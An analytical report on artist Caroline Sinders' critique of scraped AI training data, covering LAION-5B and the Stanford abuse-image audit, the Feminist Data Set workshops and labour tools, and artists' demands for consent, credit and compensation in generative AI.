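# Caroline Sinders on consent, scraping and the data behind generative AI

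## Scraped training data and Sinders' objection to it

Caroline Sinders is an artist and design researcher who founded the human rights lab Convocation Research + Design. Since 2017, Sinders has argued that people who build machine learning systems should gather data slowly and with consent, and that the communities a data set describes should help make it. But developers of generative AI (models that produce new text, images, sound or video, usually from a written prompt) rely heavily on scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. They usually do this without asking the people who made the material.

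Training data is the text, images or recordings from which a model learns patterns. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from pictures with captions. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model estimates how to remove it, using the caption as a guide. After each attempt, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next estimate more accurate. Over a very large number of attempts, the model learns statistical links between words and visual patterns, until it can start from pure noise and a new caption and produce a new picture. What it can produce depends on the content of the training pictures and their captions.

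### Making LAION-5B

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German nonprofit, built one of the largest public collections of this kind. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) describes how the team started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages copied since 2008. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot about once a month, and recent ones contain around 3 billion pages each. From the code of those pages, the LAION team extracted links to images that had alt-text, the short description a web author can add to a picture for blind visitors' screen readers to read aloud. The team used the alt-text as the images' captions.

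About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the pictures. Software threw out captions of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes, and after that came the filter that did most of the work. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, or vectors, which point in similar directions when the text fits the picture. The score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

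cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. That removed around 90 percent of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions.

LAION published an index of images hosted on other sites. Each row holds a link, a caption, the image's dimensions, the CLIP score and automatic estimates of whether the image is sexually explicit or carries a watermark. Anyone training a model on the dataset must download the images from the original sites. Nobody reviewed the image-caption pairs one by one. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that human control would be "intractable" at this size.

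Schuhmann and colleagues worked at this size partly because OpenAI and Google had not released the data behind their own models, so outside researchers could not check or repeat the work. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, and Google had trained a model called BASIC on 6.6 billion. More data also improved accuracy. With the same amount of computing, a CLIP-type model trained on the 2.32 billion English pairs classified 75.4 percent of images correctly on a standard test, against 73.9 percent for one trained on 400 million. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the data set for academic research only and advised strongly against using it in products, but they also presented Stable Diffusion, whose developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, as evidence of the data set's value. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names Midjourney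 as another image generator that drew on LAION's index.

### Abuse images in the index

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online harm, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). The group's chief technologist, David Thiel, had searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by comparing digital fingerprints, so the researchers never had to view it. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that his team began with links that LAION's own classifier had scored as probably explicit and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team then looked for pictures whose vectors were close to those of the confirmed images, which gave them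 hundreds of thousands more to scan.

The search found 3,226 suspected instances, according to 404 Media, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that some came from mainstream social media sites. A thousand links in 5.8 billion is a minute share, but the true number was probably higher. About 30 percent of the links that Thiel's team checked no longer worked, and developers may have trained on those pictures before they disappeared. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found.

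LAION's team had tried to keep such images out with a filter that relied partly on keywords such as "underaged". Thiel thought this a poor choice because people who post abuse images avoid the term, and image models barely represent the legal concept it names. He told Hendrix that the team could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the data if it had consulted a child safety organisation. If he is right, the finding is a reason not to collect data without competent review, but it doesn't show that a scraped data set must contain such images.

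LAION withdrew the data set on 19 December 2023, the day before the study's publication date. In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Its staff had compared the index with more than 16 million fingerprints, most of them from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and removed 2,236 links. They called that number an upper bound, but it is one only for images those organisations already know about. They also conceded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough. A plain list of deletions would have served as a directory of abuse images, so LAION hid the dangerous links among tens of millions of other deletions.

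The cleaned index did not change the models that developers had already trained. Thiel attributed most of the harm to those models, and estimated that thousands of them descended from Stable Diffusion 1.5. He thought they could generate abuse images partly because their training data combined pictures of children with adult sexual material, both of which may be lawful. Deleting the illegal pictures would therefore not remove the ability.

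Human Rights Watch (2024) found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B. LAION deleted the links that the organisation sent, but stressed that the material was not illegal. No list of known abuse images would have caught these photos. The complaint is that somebody collected them for a purpose neither the children nor their families had agreed to, and Sinders had been making that kind of complaint since before LAION existed.

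### From harassment research to a feminist data set

Sinders studied photography at New York University and then took a master's degree in its Interactive Telecommunications Program. In *Gamergate, Harassment and Feminist Design with Caroline Sinders*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, they said they began researching online harassment in about 2013. Much of that research concerned Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women and marginalised groups in video games. In 2015 and 2016 they were a design researcher on IBM Watson, IBM's AI product line, working on software that processes ordinary language.

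Sinders then studied the American far right during a fellowship with BuzzFeed and the art centre Eyebeam. They compiled a dictionary of hate speech to expose language that the movement used openly on social networks but that outsiders missed. In the 2017 Schloss-Post text *Building a Feminist Data Set for a Feminist AI*, Sinders recounts noticing that this work was creating a structure for capturing hate speech in bulk, possibly enough to train a machine learning system. They then wondered what they could build to counteract the hatred they were cataloguing. The result was Feminist Data Set, an art and research project begun in 2017 in which workshop groups collect and discuss texts as possible training data.

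### The case against bulk collection

Sinders makes the case in interviews, essays and workshops, which this report reconstructs as a single argument. It begins with the claim that "all data come from people", which Sinders made in Waag's *Artist Caroline Sinders on Feminist Data*, an interview with a Dutch research institute. Even when two computers measure each other's performance, Sinders argued, a person decided that the measurement was worth making. That is true, but it supports a demand for consent less than it seems to. Deciding to log a server's temperature does not entitle an engineer to be asked about every later use of the log. The premise is much stronger for photographs, because someone took them and they often show people.

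The next step in the argument, reconstructed here from the sources below, is that availability online is not explicit consent, meaning knowing agreement to a stated use. Sinders comes close to saying this in *Feminist Data Set*, an essay for the Goethe-Institut, when asking whether those who "vacuumed up" the data behind deepfake tools centred consent, paid the original creators and named them. The phrase "explicit consent" appears in SCDS's *Feminist Data Collection*, part of a course that Zeffiro and Whitwell developed from a talk and workshop by Sinders (*Creative Research and Building Feminist Data*, 2021), so the wording may be Zeffiro and Whitwell's.

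Schuhmann and colleagues, the LAION team, took the opposite view, assuming that whatever they found online "was intended to be shared freely". They notified nobody and treated obeying robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists pages that automated crawlers should leave alone, as enough for consent. They also reported that the University of Washington's human subjects office required no ethics review, partly because the data was public. But they conceded that the people in a photograph might never have agreed to its upload, which weakens their case. Photographers who post on a large platform don't control its robots.txt file, and a child in a photograph has even less say. An operator who allowed crawlers in 2015 so that search engines could find the site wasn't making a decision about image generators either.

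Sinders' earlier research complicates a strict rule of consent. They watched Gamergate's online spaces without announcing themselves, and when another researcher objected, Sinders answered that an announcement would have invited harassment. The hate speech dictionary presumably also recorded the words of people who had not agreed to it. Sinders' argument is consistent only if it makes an exception for studying people who do harm. One could defend that exception on the grounds that the harassers were the stronger party, but then power matters as well as consent.

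Sinders' argument also concerns provenance, the record of where data came from, who made it and on what terms the collector obtained it. In 2017, Sinders wanted their data set to include the origins of feminist terms and, where possible, who created them. Later, in Reimagining the Internet's *Caroline Sinders Wants to Design Online Spaces for Safety*, they compared making software to building a toaster by hand and asking who made each screw and how it was obtained. They also wondered why data sets have no standard labels, which they called "data ingredients".

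The claim that bulk collection destroys such a record is again a reconstruction, and LAION-5B only partly supports it. The index keeps the address of every picture, which provides some provenance. But an address may not reveal the photographer or the terms of use, and it becomes less useful each year as links die. This was still a good record by industry standards. Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it, and he told Hendrix that he suspected similar problems in commercial models whose training data outsiders could not inspect.

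The conclusion drawn from these premises is that whoever collects the data decides how other people appear in it and who benefits. Cong and Zheng (2021), in *Building a Feminist Dataset*, quote project documentation from 2020 in which Sinders asks what a data set about a community, made by that community, would be. Sinders answers, "It can be a self-portrait, it can be protest". Sinders' own statements support the conclusion about unequal power more directly than they support the reasoning from lost consent and lost records, which is a reconstruction.

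LAION-5B illustrates the conclusion. Its image descriptions came from alt-text written by strangers. Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP, a model built by OpenAI, to select the descriptions that were good enough to keep, and acknowledged that the data set therefore took on CLIP's flaws and biases. Unpaid volunteers did the work, with sponsorship from Hugging Face and from Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion. Nobody notified the people in the pictures, who almost certainly received nothing.

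LAION's defenders can answer that the organisation was also acting against concentrated power. Before LAION-5B, only a few corporate laboratories held image collections of this size. Publishing the index let other researchers study and criticise such data, which led to Thiel's audit. This did redistribute power, but to smaller laboratories rather than to the people in the data, who are Sinders' concern.

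### Permission, provenance and power

People who object to scraping often combine complaints that need different remedies. One complaint is that the maker of a work, or the person shown in it, did not agree to its use, which a collector can address by asking permission. Another is that nobody can tell who made an item or how it got into the dataset, which calls for better records. A third complaint, unequal power, is harder to remedy. A photographer may agree to a use and have their name recorded, but still have no say over how a model's developers caption the picture, what they build with it or who earns money from it. Artists later demanded consent, credit and compensation together, while copyright courts mainly decide whether copying needed permission.

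Feminist Data Set itself shows that a dataset can address one of these complaints without addressing the others. Participants bring texts by hand and generally know who wrote them, but that doesn't mean the writers were asked for permission. Sinders also admits that, despite the care taken, the collection holds more work by white women and by cisgender women than by other writers. They attribute the imbalance to publishing, where white women get into print more often than Black, Indigenous and trans writers.

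## Feminist Data Set: collecting data slowly and in groups, from 2017

Sinders expected Feminist Data Set to be a short project. They told The Good Robot that they needed a "palate cleanser" after years of studying harassment and white supremacy, and were curious whether feminist AI could exist. At first they thought mainly about data. By 2020, as Sinders explained in *Examining Human Labor Behind AI*, they planned to question every stage of building a machine learning system, from collecting and labelling data to choosing an algorithm, training a model and designing a chatbot around it.

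### The first workshop

The first group met at SPACE Art and Technology in London from 6 to 8 October 2017. Sinders describes the method in the Schloss-Post text. The participants began by agreeing on a definition of feminism, which gave them a basis for accepting or refusing texts. They chose an intersectional definition, which considers how gender combines with race, class, disability and other parts of identity, and discussed what "intersectional" meant to them.

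They then wrote themes, questions and possible contents on sticky notes. Sinders listed "gender fluidity" and "misogyny" under concepts, "mothering" and "disrupt" under actions, and "queer theory" under ideologies. The content heading includes Mary Shelley and bell hooks as well as "saucepan" and "weather data", and a heading for undefined terms includes "virginity" and "laws + legality". *The Feminist Data Set Project* (Durusau, 2018) quotes the journalist Katharine Schwab on a later session, where Sinders gave people five minutes to write notes before the whole group arranged them, from broad ideologies down to single works.

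Every participant in London brought material, mostly text. The items included the novel *I Love Dick*, Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto", lyrics by the musician Peaches, the poem "I Want a Dyke for President", and Shelley's *Frankenstein* with a feminist essay about it. The group debated whether to include each item, what it meant and how to label it. In machine learning, a label is a description attached to an item so that a model can learn the category.

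The participants also wrote a short manifesto to guide the collecting. They chose dominance as their theme, asked how fiction, theory, music and art express it, and declared that they were making something "to question dominance". They recorded that their material came from the late 1800s, the 1960s and the 1980s onwards, which leaves out *Frankenstein*, published in 1818. The error is small, but it shows that people can misrecord the origins of data even when they collect it by hand.

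The group wanted its data set to help train an AI to find feminist and intersectional thinking in online media. Such a system normally also needs examples of other writing to learn the difference, but Sinders mentions none. The later plan for a chatbot called for different material, since a chatbot needs many recorded or written conversations, as Sinders noted in *Chat Bots and Data Collection as Art and Political Protest*. The London participants had chosen works that mattered to them, which led to a good discussion but did not produce a suitable training set for either task.

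### Slow data and its rules

Sinders told Waag that they think of the method as "slow data, like farm-to-table data", and in the chatbot essay they compare it to the slow food movement. Farm-to-table restaurants buy from farms they know, and Sinders wants people to choose data with similar care, so that a data set becomes an archive. Working slowly gives a group time to argue about a text and to change its rules.

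The London workshop ran over three days, while IDAH's *Feminist Data Set Workshop* (2019), at Indiana University, lasted two hours. The online instructions in SCDS's *Contributing to Feminist Data* allow two minutes to list topics, two to develop one, 45 to 60 to find a suitable text and two to send it to Sinders. At about an hour per text, collecting a million texts would take 500 people a year of full-time work.

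Sinders, who describes themself as the "architect of the data set", sets some of the rules. The material should be intersectional and open to the experiences of trans women and women of colour. Each community then adds its own requirements, including for the software the project uses. One group may put accessibility for disabled people first, while another may insist on open-source programs. Writing for the Goethe-Institut, Sinders therefore expected findings specific to each workshop and perhaps no single framework.

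In Grammens' *Caroline Sinders*, a podcast interview from about spring 2022, Sinders explained the test for admitting a text. Unequal pay is a feminist issue, but an article about it passes only if it goes beyond stating that men and women earn different amounts, for example by distinguishing the pay of Black, Latina, Indigenous, white and trans people. The test therefore covers how a text describes people as well as its subject. Sinders said that explaining the difference takes a workshop.

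Sinders' test is also hard to apply consistently. The invitation to a 2019 session at the Berlin conference re:publica gave Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* as an example of suitable material. Critics including bell hooks have long objected that the book treats the problems of white middle-class housewives as those of women in general, so a strict reading of the test might exclude it.

Once the material is collected, Sinders reviews it, asking whether it is too white, too North American, too academic or too colloquial. White women were still over-represented after the review. From the beginning the project had "no citation requirements", which in context seems to mean that a work need not be widely cited to qualify. Sinders describes the rule's purpose as political and equitable, since writers whom publishers neglect are also cited too little.

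Sinders responded to the imbalance with a stricter rule that the project would take no more texts by white women unless the texts related directly to the workshop's location. Sinders calls the imbalance a failure but considers exposing failures part of the project's purpose.

The new rule applies only to later additions, and the local exception could still admit many white authors in a city such as London or Berlin. The rule also requires somebody to decide which writers are white women, perhaps from a short biography. Organisers would then classify people by race and gender without asking them, which is awkward for a project about consent. Sinders gives no figures for the collection before or after the change, so its effect is unknown.

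### Paying the people who label data

The project's second stage was data cleaning, in which people correct and label material before anyone trains a model on it. Companies often buy this work through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In *"Technically" Responsible*, a summer 2020 essay from New Design Congress, Cade Diehm and Sinders cite an estimate that Mechanical Turk workers earned about $2 an hour on average. Sinders concluded that a feminist project couldn't use such a service and set out to make an alternative.

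The result was Technically Responsible Knowledge (TRK), a labelling tool and wage calculator. Mozilla Foundation's *TRK Wage Calculator* (2020) credits Diehm with creative direction and Ian Ardouin Fumat with development. Sinders interviewed more than a dozen gig workers and spent a month doing tasks on Mechanical Turk. They also talked to people who commission such work and found that even those who wanted to pay fairly set prices too low, because the platform did not show how the price related to the time a task took.

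The calculator has three sliders, according to The Nation's *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence*: the number of images to label, the price per task and the time per task. Sinders told Grammens that it assumes an eight-hour paid day with breaks and lunch, which leaves about six and a half hours of work. If w is a living hourly wage and t is the number of seconds a task takes, that description implies a minimum price of

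price per task = 8w ÷ (6.5 × 3,600 ÷ t)

Sinders tentatively put a living wage in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, at $16 an hour. A worker who needs 20 seconds per task can complete 1,170 in a day and should earn $128, or about 11 cents a task, which matches the threshold Sinders mentioned. The calculation assumes the next task is always ready, so a worker who has to search for tasks would need more per task.

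TRK only shows what a fair price would be. Sinders had wanted it to handle payments too, but realised that this would mean running a startup, which they had no money for. In 2019 they asked workshop participants from more than ten countries to imagine a feminist Mechanical Turk. The participants struggled to improve it as a for-profit company and proposed placing it in local government, a public library or a large nonprofit. Diehm and Sinders concluded that a for-profit platform cannot be intersectionally feminist. The workshops are weak evidence for such a general claim, because they show what participants could imagine, not how nonprofit platforms treat workers.

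The labelling tool also deals with provenance. In Silicon Republic's *How this machine learning researcher brings art and data together* (2022), Sinders said they wanted a data set to include a summary of who made it, where it came from and why it exists. They also wanted it to have a date, because they think data sets should eventually expire. Such a record would credit the people who assemble and label a collection, which rarely happens, but would not by itself credit the writers of each text.

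Workshop participants also do data work, but paying them by the task might make a workshop too much like Mechanical Turk. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) identify this tension in *Reimagining Data Work*, their study of participatory annotation workshops. They wanted to acknowledge participants' labour materially without reducing their relationship with researchers to a transaction.

### The Amsterdam students' attempt

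In 2021 Yan Cong and Kristen Zheng, students at the University of Amsterdam, tried to follow Sinders' method without her. They took two criteria from the project's documentation. The data had to be feminist and intersectional, and it had to be written text, some of it colloquial so that a chatbot could learn from it. They chose childcare as their theme to keep the work manageable.

They started with Google, knowing that its rankings favour popular sites. They searched for terms such as "unpaid work", "migrant labor" and "universal childcare" along with "mother" and "female". Searching the whole web was still inefficient, so they restricted their queries to sites where they expected to find intersectional feminist writing, and read beyond the first few pages of results. For conversational text, they looked for feminist discussions on Reddit and other public forums but avoided semi-open platforms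 such as Facebook.

The first of two difficulties Cong and Zheng ran into was scale. They had never meant to produce a usable training set, but doing the work by hand showed them how far the method was from producing the amount of data machine learning needs. They suggested recruiting a network of volunteers, like the Art + Feminism supporters who hold events to add articles about women and people of colour to Wikipedia. Each volunteer would still need to understand the test for intersectional writing.

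The other difficulty was privacy. Collecting data about a neglected group can make its members more visible but also expose them to surveillance. Cong and Zheng thought public articles on childcare posed little danger, but warned that more sensitive subjects would be different. For forums, they chose to take posts only from fully open spaces, and they don't mention asking the people who wrote them. This is more cautious than bulk scraping because a person read each item, but it still treats public availability as sufficient, which is close to the assumption behind LAION-5B. A parent describing childcare problems on Reddit may not expect to help train a chatbot.

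### A collection without a model

Feminist Data Set has produced workshops, essays, printed matter, documentation, the TRK tools and a collection of texts. Sinders' project page lists showings at the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts and the SOHO20 gallery, among other venues. Sinders has not reported that a model was trained on the collection. In the 2022 interview with Grammens, Sinders said the next step was to generate a model and that they were looking for money to do it. They said the project had taken so long partly because arts funding was hard to get for this kind of technical research.

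Sinders predicted that the model would be "extraordinarily misshapen" because the collection mixes articles, poems, song lyrics and transcripts of conversations. A language model learns which words tend to follow others, and those patterns differ between these forms. A very large collection can supply many examples of each form, but a small one may leave the model with fragments of several styles. Sinders said the model would be useful only to them and that its performance was almost an afterthought.

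This is a reasonable position for an art project. Site Gallery, which hosted Sinders for a digital residency, also uses the toaster comparison, citing Thomas Thwaites, who set out to build one from scratch. Thwaites's toaster could teach people something about manufacturing without competing with those in the shops. Similarly, a person who spends an hour finding one suitable text learns how many decisions a scraped data set hides. But without a trained model, the project cannot show that slow collection is a practical way to build AI, and its intended chatbot is still only a plan.

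The method has continued through teaching. In *Conversation with Caroline Sinders* (Hopkinson, 2024), Sinders said that UKAI, a Canadian arts organisation, had invited them to help write a toolkit and run workshops based on the project. UKAI had developed the programme from a year of surveys and community meetings. After the 2024 US election, Sinders said in Siegel Family Endowment's *Embedding Community in Tech* that they distinguish art made by building models and curating data sets from prompt-driven generative AI. Feminist Data Set is the first kind of work, although so far it has only the data and no model.

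### Participants' consent and authors' consent

*The Call for Feminist Data* (2018), a manifesto that reuses the London group's statement of aims, states the aim of creating "slow data, consensual data and consensual software". It does not specify whose consent. At least two groups have a claim to be asked: the participants who choose and discuss the texts, and the texts' authors.

The project treats its participants well. They choose to attend, help set the rules and can argue against including a text. In London, where the material included published books and song lyrics, the writers had no such role. In her account, Sinders does not mention asking Haraway, Peaches or any other living writer. The organisers of the 2019 Berlin session suggested bringing Beyoncé's *Lemonade*, and the online instructions for finding and submitting a text include no step for seeking permission.

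Sinders does not appear to have answered this objection directly. The closest reply is in the Goethe-Institut essay, where Sinders writes that communities often drive what the workshops produce and adds, "I see this as a form of consent". But participants can only consent to giving their own time and ideas. They can't consent for Haraway to the use of her essay as training data. By the test Sinders applies to deepfake tools in the same essay, Feminist Data Set probably does well on credit, but there is no evidence that it obtained authors' consent or paid them.

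One could answer that nobody has yet trained a model on the texts, so the workshops have used them much as a reading group would, and people don't usually ask an author before discussing a book. This is a good defence of the project so far, but it would not cover training a model, which was the stated purpose from the first workshop. Another answer is that a small art project has little power over a star such as Beyoncé. This is partly convincing, because Sinders objects to unequal power as well as to missing consent, but it would not apply to a little-known blogger whose work a participant submits.

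Other feminist writers on data were also slow to treat consent as a separate requirement. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) proposed it as a possible addition to the seven principles in their 2020 book, *Data Feminism*. Sinders' project had included the word in its manifesto six years earlier, without working out what consent required for authors.

The project could meet its own standard and keep the workshops. Participants could contribute their own writing, which would also come closer to Sinders' idea of a data set as a community's self-portrait. They could use works old enough to be out of copyright, such as *Frankenstein*, whose author is no longer alive to ask. For newer works, they could write to the author to ask permission, and the project's slow pace would leave time for a reply.

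## Consent, credit and compensation: Sinders' response to generative AI, 2022 to 2024

Until 2022, few artists could see what a model had learned from their work. In late August that year, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for free, and users soon found that adding an artist's name to a prompt produced imitations of that artist's work. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator who paints fantasy landscapes for games, became a more popular prompt than Picasso, as Heikkilä (2022) reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it*. Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reports 93,000 prompts with his name on Stable Diffusion alone. Pictures falsely credited to Rutkowski were making his real work harder to find in internet searches.

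At first this only worked for artists whose pictures appeared often in the training data. DreamBooth, a technique for fine-tuning an existing model (training it a little further on a few new examples), soon removed that limit. In *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) describes how Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, used it to fine-tune a model on 32 pictures by the Los Angeles illustrator Hollie Mengert. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Kalu then gave away the model, which imitated Mengert's style when a user typed her name.

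Mengert found out the next day. She told Baio that she would have refused if Kalu had asked, and that she couldn't have given permission for some of the pictures anyway, because clients such as Disney owned them.

Mengert's case complicates Sinders' argument against bulk collection. The underlying model was built from scraped data, but what upset her came from a small data set that Kalu had refined himself, and everyone knew whose work it was.

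### The 2023 roundtable

*Artist's roundtable*, by Salvaggio, Fefegha and colleagues, records a conversation that Sinders led for The New Real Magazine in 2023 with three other artists who work with generative AI. Sinders asked what artists want from AI and gave their own answer first, calling consent, credit and compensation "a major thing for me". Sinders wished people could discuss generative AI without sounding alarmist, but expected it to do damage, such as shrinking fellowships for artists. They also worried that clients who already underpay for fast work would allow even less time for the slow parts of making art.

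Monica Boța-Moisin, not Sinders, coined the phrase "consent, credit and compensation" in 2017, in a campaign to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property, according to *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025). In July 2023 the artist Karla Ortiz (2023) told a US Senate hearing that developers often trained on work "taken without our consent, without any credit, and without any compensation". That December, staff at the FTC (2023), the US consumer protection and competition agency, grouped creators' requests under much the same headings. Under consent, they quoted a call for a system that is "opt-in. Not opt-out", meaning developers would need permission before using a work.

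Artists disagreed about the tools themselves. *Studying Artist Sentiments around AI-generated Artwork* (2023) describes a community in which some welcomed a new way of working and others joined a "Say NO to AI Art" movement. At the roundtable, Amelia Winger-Bearskin said she often met people angry that any artist would use the technology. Sinders replied that they had built a career on using tools to criticise them, and that people who resist a technology need allies with inside knowledge of it.

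This is a good defence of work that teaches its audience something about the tool. It is a weaker defence of an artist who pays for the commercial generator they criticise, since the company earns money and the people whose pictures it scraped still get nothing.

### What the demands require of a developer

Sinders did not define the three terms at the roundtable. Kyi and colleagues did, and they tested them in interviews with 20 designers, writers and programmers, whom they recruited through personal contacts and the freelance site Fiverr. The interviewees' average age was about 29. Such a sample can show how the demands differ in practice, but not how common each opinion is.

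Kyi and colleagues define consent as informed and freely given. Before training, a developer would have to find the maker of each work, explain how it would be used and how long it would be kept, and accept a refusal without penalizing the maker. Almost all the interviewees wanted to be asked. Some would agree now but might refuse once the tools could threaten their jobs, so Kyi and colleagues recommend asking again as the technology advances. They don't think a later refusal should force a developer to remove work from a finished model. This limit is practical because reliably removing one picture means retraining the model. But it gives most weight to the first request, when artists know least about what the model will be able to do.

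Objecting afterwards also has limits, because one developer can't stop others from imitating an artist. Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. Someone then built a separate generator to imitate Rutkowski, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*.

To give credit, a developer has to record whose work it collects to train a model. It could then publish a list of contributors. Naming the artists behind a particular output is much harder, because the model combines patterns from a very large number of pictures. Some interviewees didn't want credit because they thought they were too little known for it to matter, thought their employer should have it, or feared being linked to whatever users generated. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work.

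All 20 interviewees wanted compensation, although many employees thought their salary covered it while they stayed in the job. It is difficult to set a rate for scraped data. At one cent per picture, the 2.32 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B would cost a developer about $23 million, and an illustrator with 500 pictures among them would receive $5. At a dollar each, the developer would owe $2.3 billion and the illustrator would receive $500. Kyi and colleagues suggest that unions or professional associations set baseline rates, for example as royalties. Several interviewees cared much more about their personal projects than about work for an employer, and even a good rate would not satisfy the one who said he would never want anybody to profit from his personal projects.

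Kalu credited Mengert without her consent, and this made things worse. He told Baio that he had used her name for the model to avoid hiding her influence, but Mengert found the name the most invasive part. He renamed the model within minutes of hearing this. A company could also pay Disney, the owner, to license Mengert's Disney illustrations without anyone asking or paying her.

Pay doesn't guarantee free consent either. A programmer told Kyi and colleagues that his employer could do whatever it wanted with his code, so staff couldn't really refuse. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that copyright might be the wrong tool for addressing generative AI's effects on consent, attribution and fair pay.

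### Curated data and commercial prompts

In the Siegel Family Endowment conversation, Sinders distinguished between building models on curated data and prompting a generator. The distinction depends on who chooses the data.

The other roundtable artists gave examples of the difference. Eryk Salvaggio described training an older type of image generator on flowers and ballet dancers together, so that it produced hybrids of the two. Lex Fefegha had trained his own models before he used Midjourney for an installation about weather and history. He found he had less control with Midjourney and had to learn how it interpreted prompts, especially when his subject was hip hop or Blackness.

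Sinders does not rank one category above the other. They noted at the roundtable that experienced artists often use a tool in ways its makers never planned, and that a generated image may be one part of a much larger series. Their work with Salvaggio fits neither category well, because it provokes errors in existing AI systems and turns those errors into art.

The distinction matters for consent because an artist who builds a data set can ask the people who made its contents, whereas someone who types a prompt into Midjourney can't, because the company has already chosen the data. Kalu had that chance, since he curated his data and trained a model with it, but he did not contact Mengert. Her permission would also have covered only 32 pictures, not the scraped collection that gave Stable Diffusion its general ability to produce images. An artist who fine-tunes a commercial model on a consensual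 data set has the same problem.

### Deepfakes and the people they show

Sinders extends the argument from data to output in the undated Goethe-Institut essay, which discusses deepfakes (realistic synthetic images or recordings that usually show real people). Sinders would first ask why a deepfake tool exists, how it harms people and what it adds to society, and then demand that it stop using real people in its output. They would ask about consent, payment and credit for the training data only after that.

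The people shown in a tool's output may not be the people in its training data. A company could record the faces of a thousand paid, fully consenting actors and then sell a tool that puts a stranger's face into a pornographic film. The actors' consent would not protect the stranger. This is the clearest case in Sinders' work of a harm that better data collection cannot prevent.

However, Sinders moves between two rules. The demand to stop using real people would rule out all deepfakes of them, while in the essay's conclusion Sinders objects at least to those "made without a person's consent". The second rule is easier to defend because it would let an actor license a digital double, or a patient who can no longer speak use a copy of their own voice. It would be harder to enforce because a company would have to check that the person in an uploaded photograph had agreed.

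Both rules could also block satire. Steph Maj Swanson, who exhibited with Sinders in 2023, used deepfakes in the film *Suicide III* to stage invented political events about the government and AI companies. If satirists needed permission from every official they depicted, those officials could veto the satire. Sinders' first question, about what a tool adds to society, allows for an exception, but someone would have to decide which uses deserve it.

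### The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group

Swanson and Sinders showed their work as members of the Algorithmic Resistance Research Group, or ARRG!, a loose network of artists founded by Salvaggio. The group's *ARRG!* (2023) describes the exhibition, which ran from 10 to 13 August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The artists played films on two screens in the AI Village, where hackers were searching for weaknesses in large language models. The group wanted people affected by automated systems to understand how those systems work.

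Salvaggio published his notes for the group's panel in Cybernetic Forests as *The Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (ARRG!)*. He listed data rights first among the subjects the group hoped to discuss, followed by stereotypes, ecological harm and political risk. The last item was that hackers testing the models might be working for AI companies for free, a complaint about compensation at the event itself.

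One of the two works Sinders showed, *Anger Disgust Fear Happiness Sadness Surprise*, is named after the six emotions that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen treated as universal in a coding system for facial expressions. Most emotion recognition software relies on those categories. The film is about how machines mistake a facial expression for a feeling, and whether everyone is equally free to show emotion. Even with consent from every person in its photographs, a company could still train its software on a mistaken theory of how faces show emotion.

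The other work, *The Rig, 01*, is set in a future Louisiana, Sinders' home state, after climate change has accelerated. Sinders voices the narrator, who has made a home on an abandoned oil rig where magnolias grow from a barrel. Sinders wanted to connect AI with its effects on land and climate. Getting consent from the people who made the training data would not reduce those effects.

### Open reuse against consent

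The panel's discussion of consent came from Salvaggio, not Sinders. He asked whether sharing a picture online should let any company use it to build a tool that may put the artist out of work. He also saw "sincere tensions between open access and consent". Research, remix, collage and sampling all depend on reusing material in ways its makers did not expect, but people may stop putting care into what they publish if they have no control over it. Salvaggio said he did not know how to resolve these tensions.

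The objection is serious for Sinders, because a strict rule requiring permission first would stop much of the work they value. A collage artist working from old magazines would need permission from every photographer, and a company could refuse to let a researcher examine its pictures for bias. The rule would also have prevented Thiel's audit of LAION-5B.

Licences offer a partial answer. Tech Policy Press' *A New Contract for Artists in the Age of Generative AI* describes share-alike licences, which let anyone reuse a work if they credit its maker and share the result under the same terms. Makers set these conditions in advance, so remixers do not need to ask each one for permission. This helps only when the maker has chosen a licence, and most people who post photographs never do.

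Another answer would be that training on artists' work becomes unacceptable when the model replaces them. Kalu argued that training was legal and transformative, and that a model of about 4 gigabytes could not contain the more than 100 terabytes of pictures it was trained on. He was right that the model can't hold copies of all those pictures, but Mengert's complaint was that nobody had asked her. When Baio asked him about artists' control, Kalu hesitated and conceded that this case "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". Salvaggio made a similar point when he rejected the argument that culture has always worked by borrowing, because nobody had automated the borrowing before.

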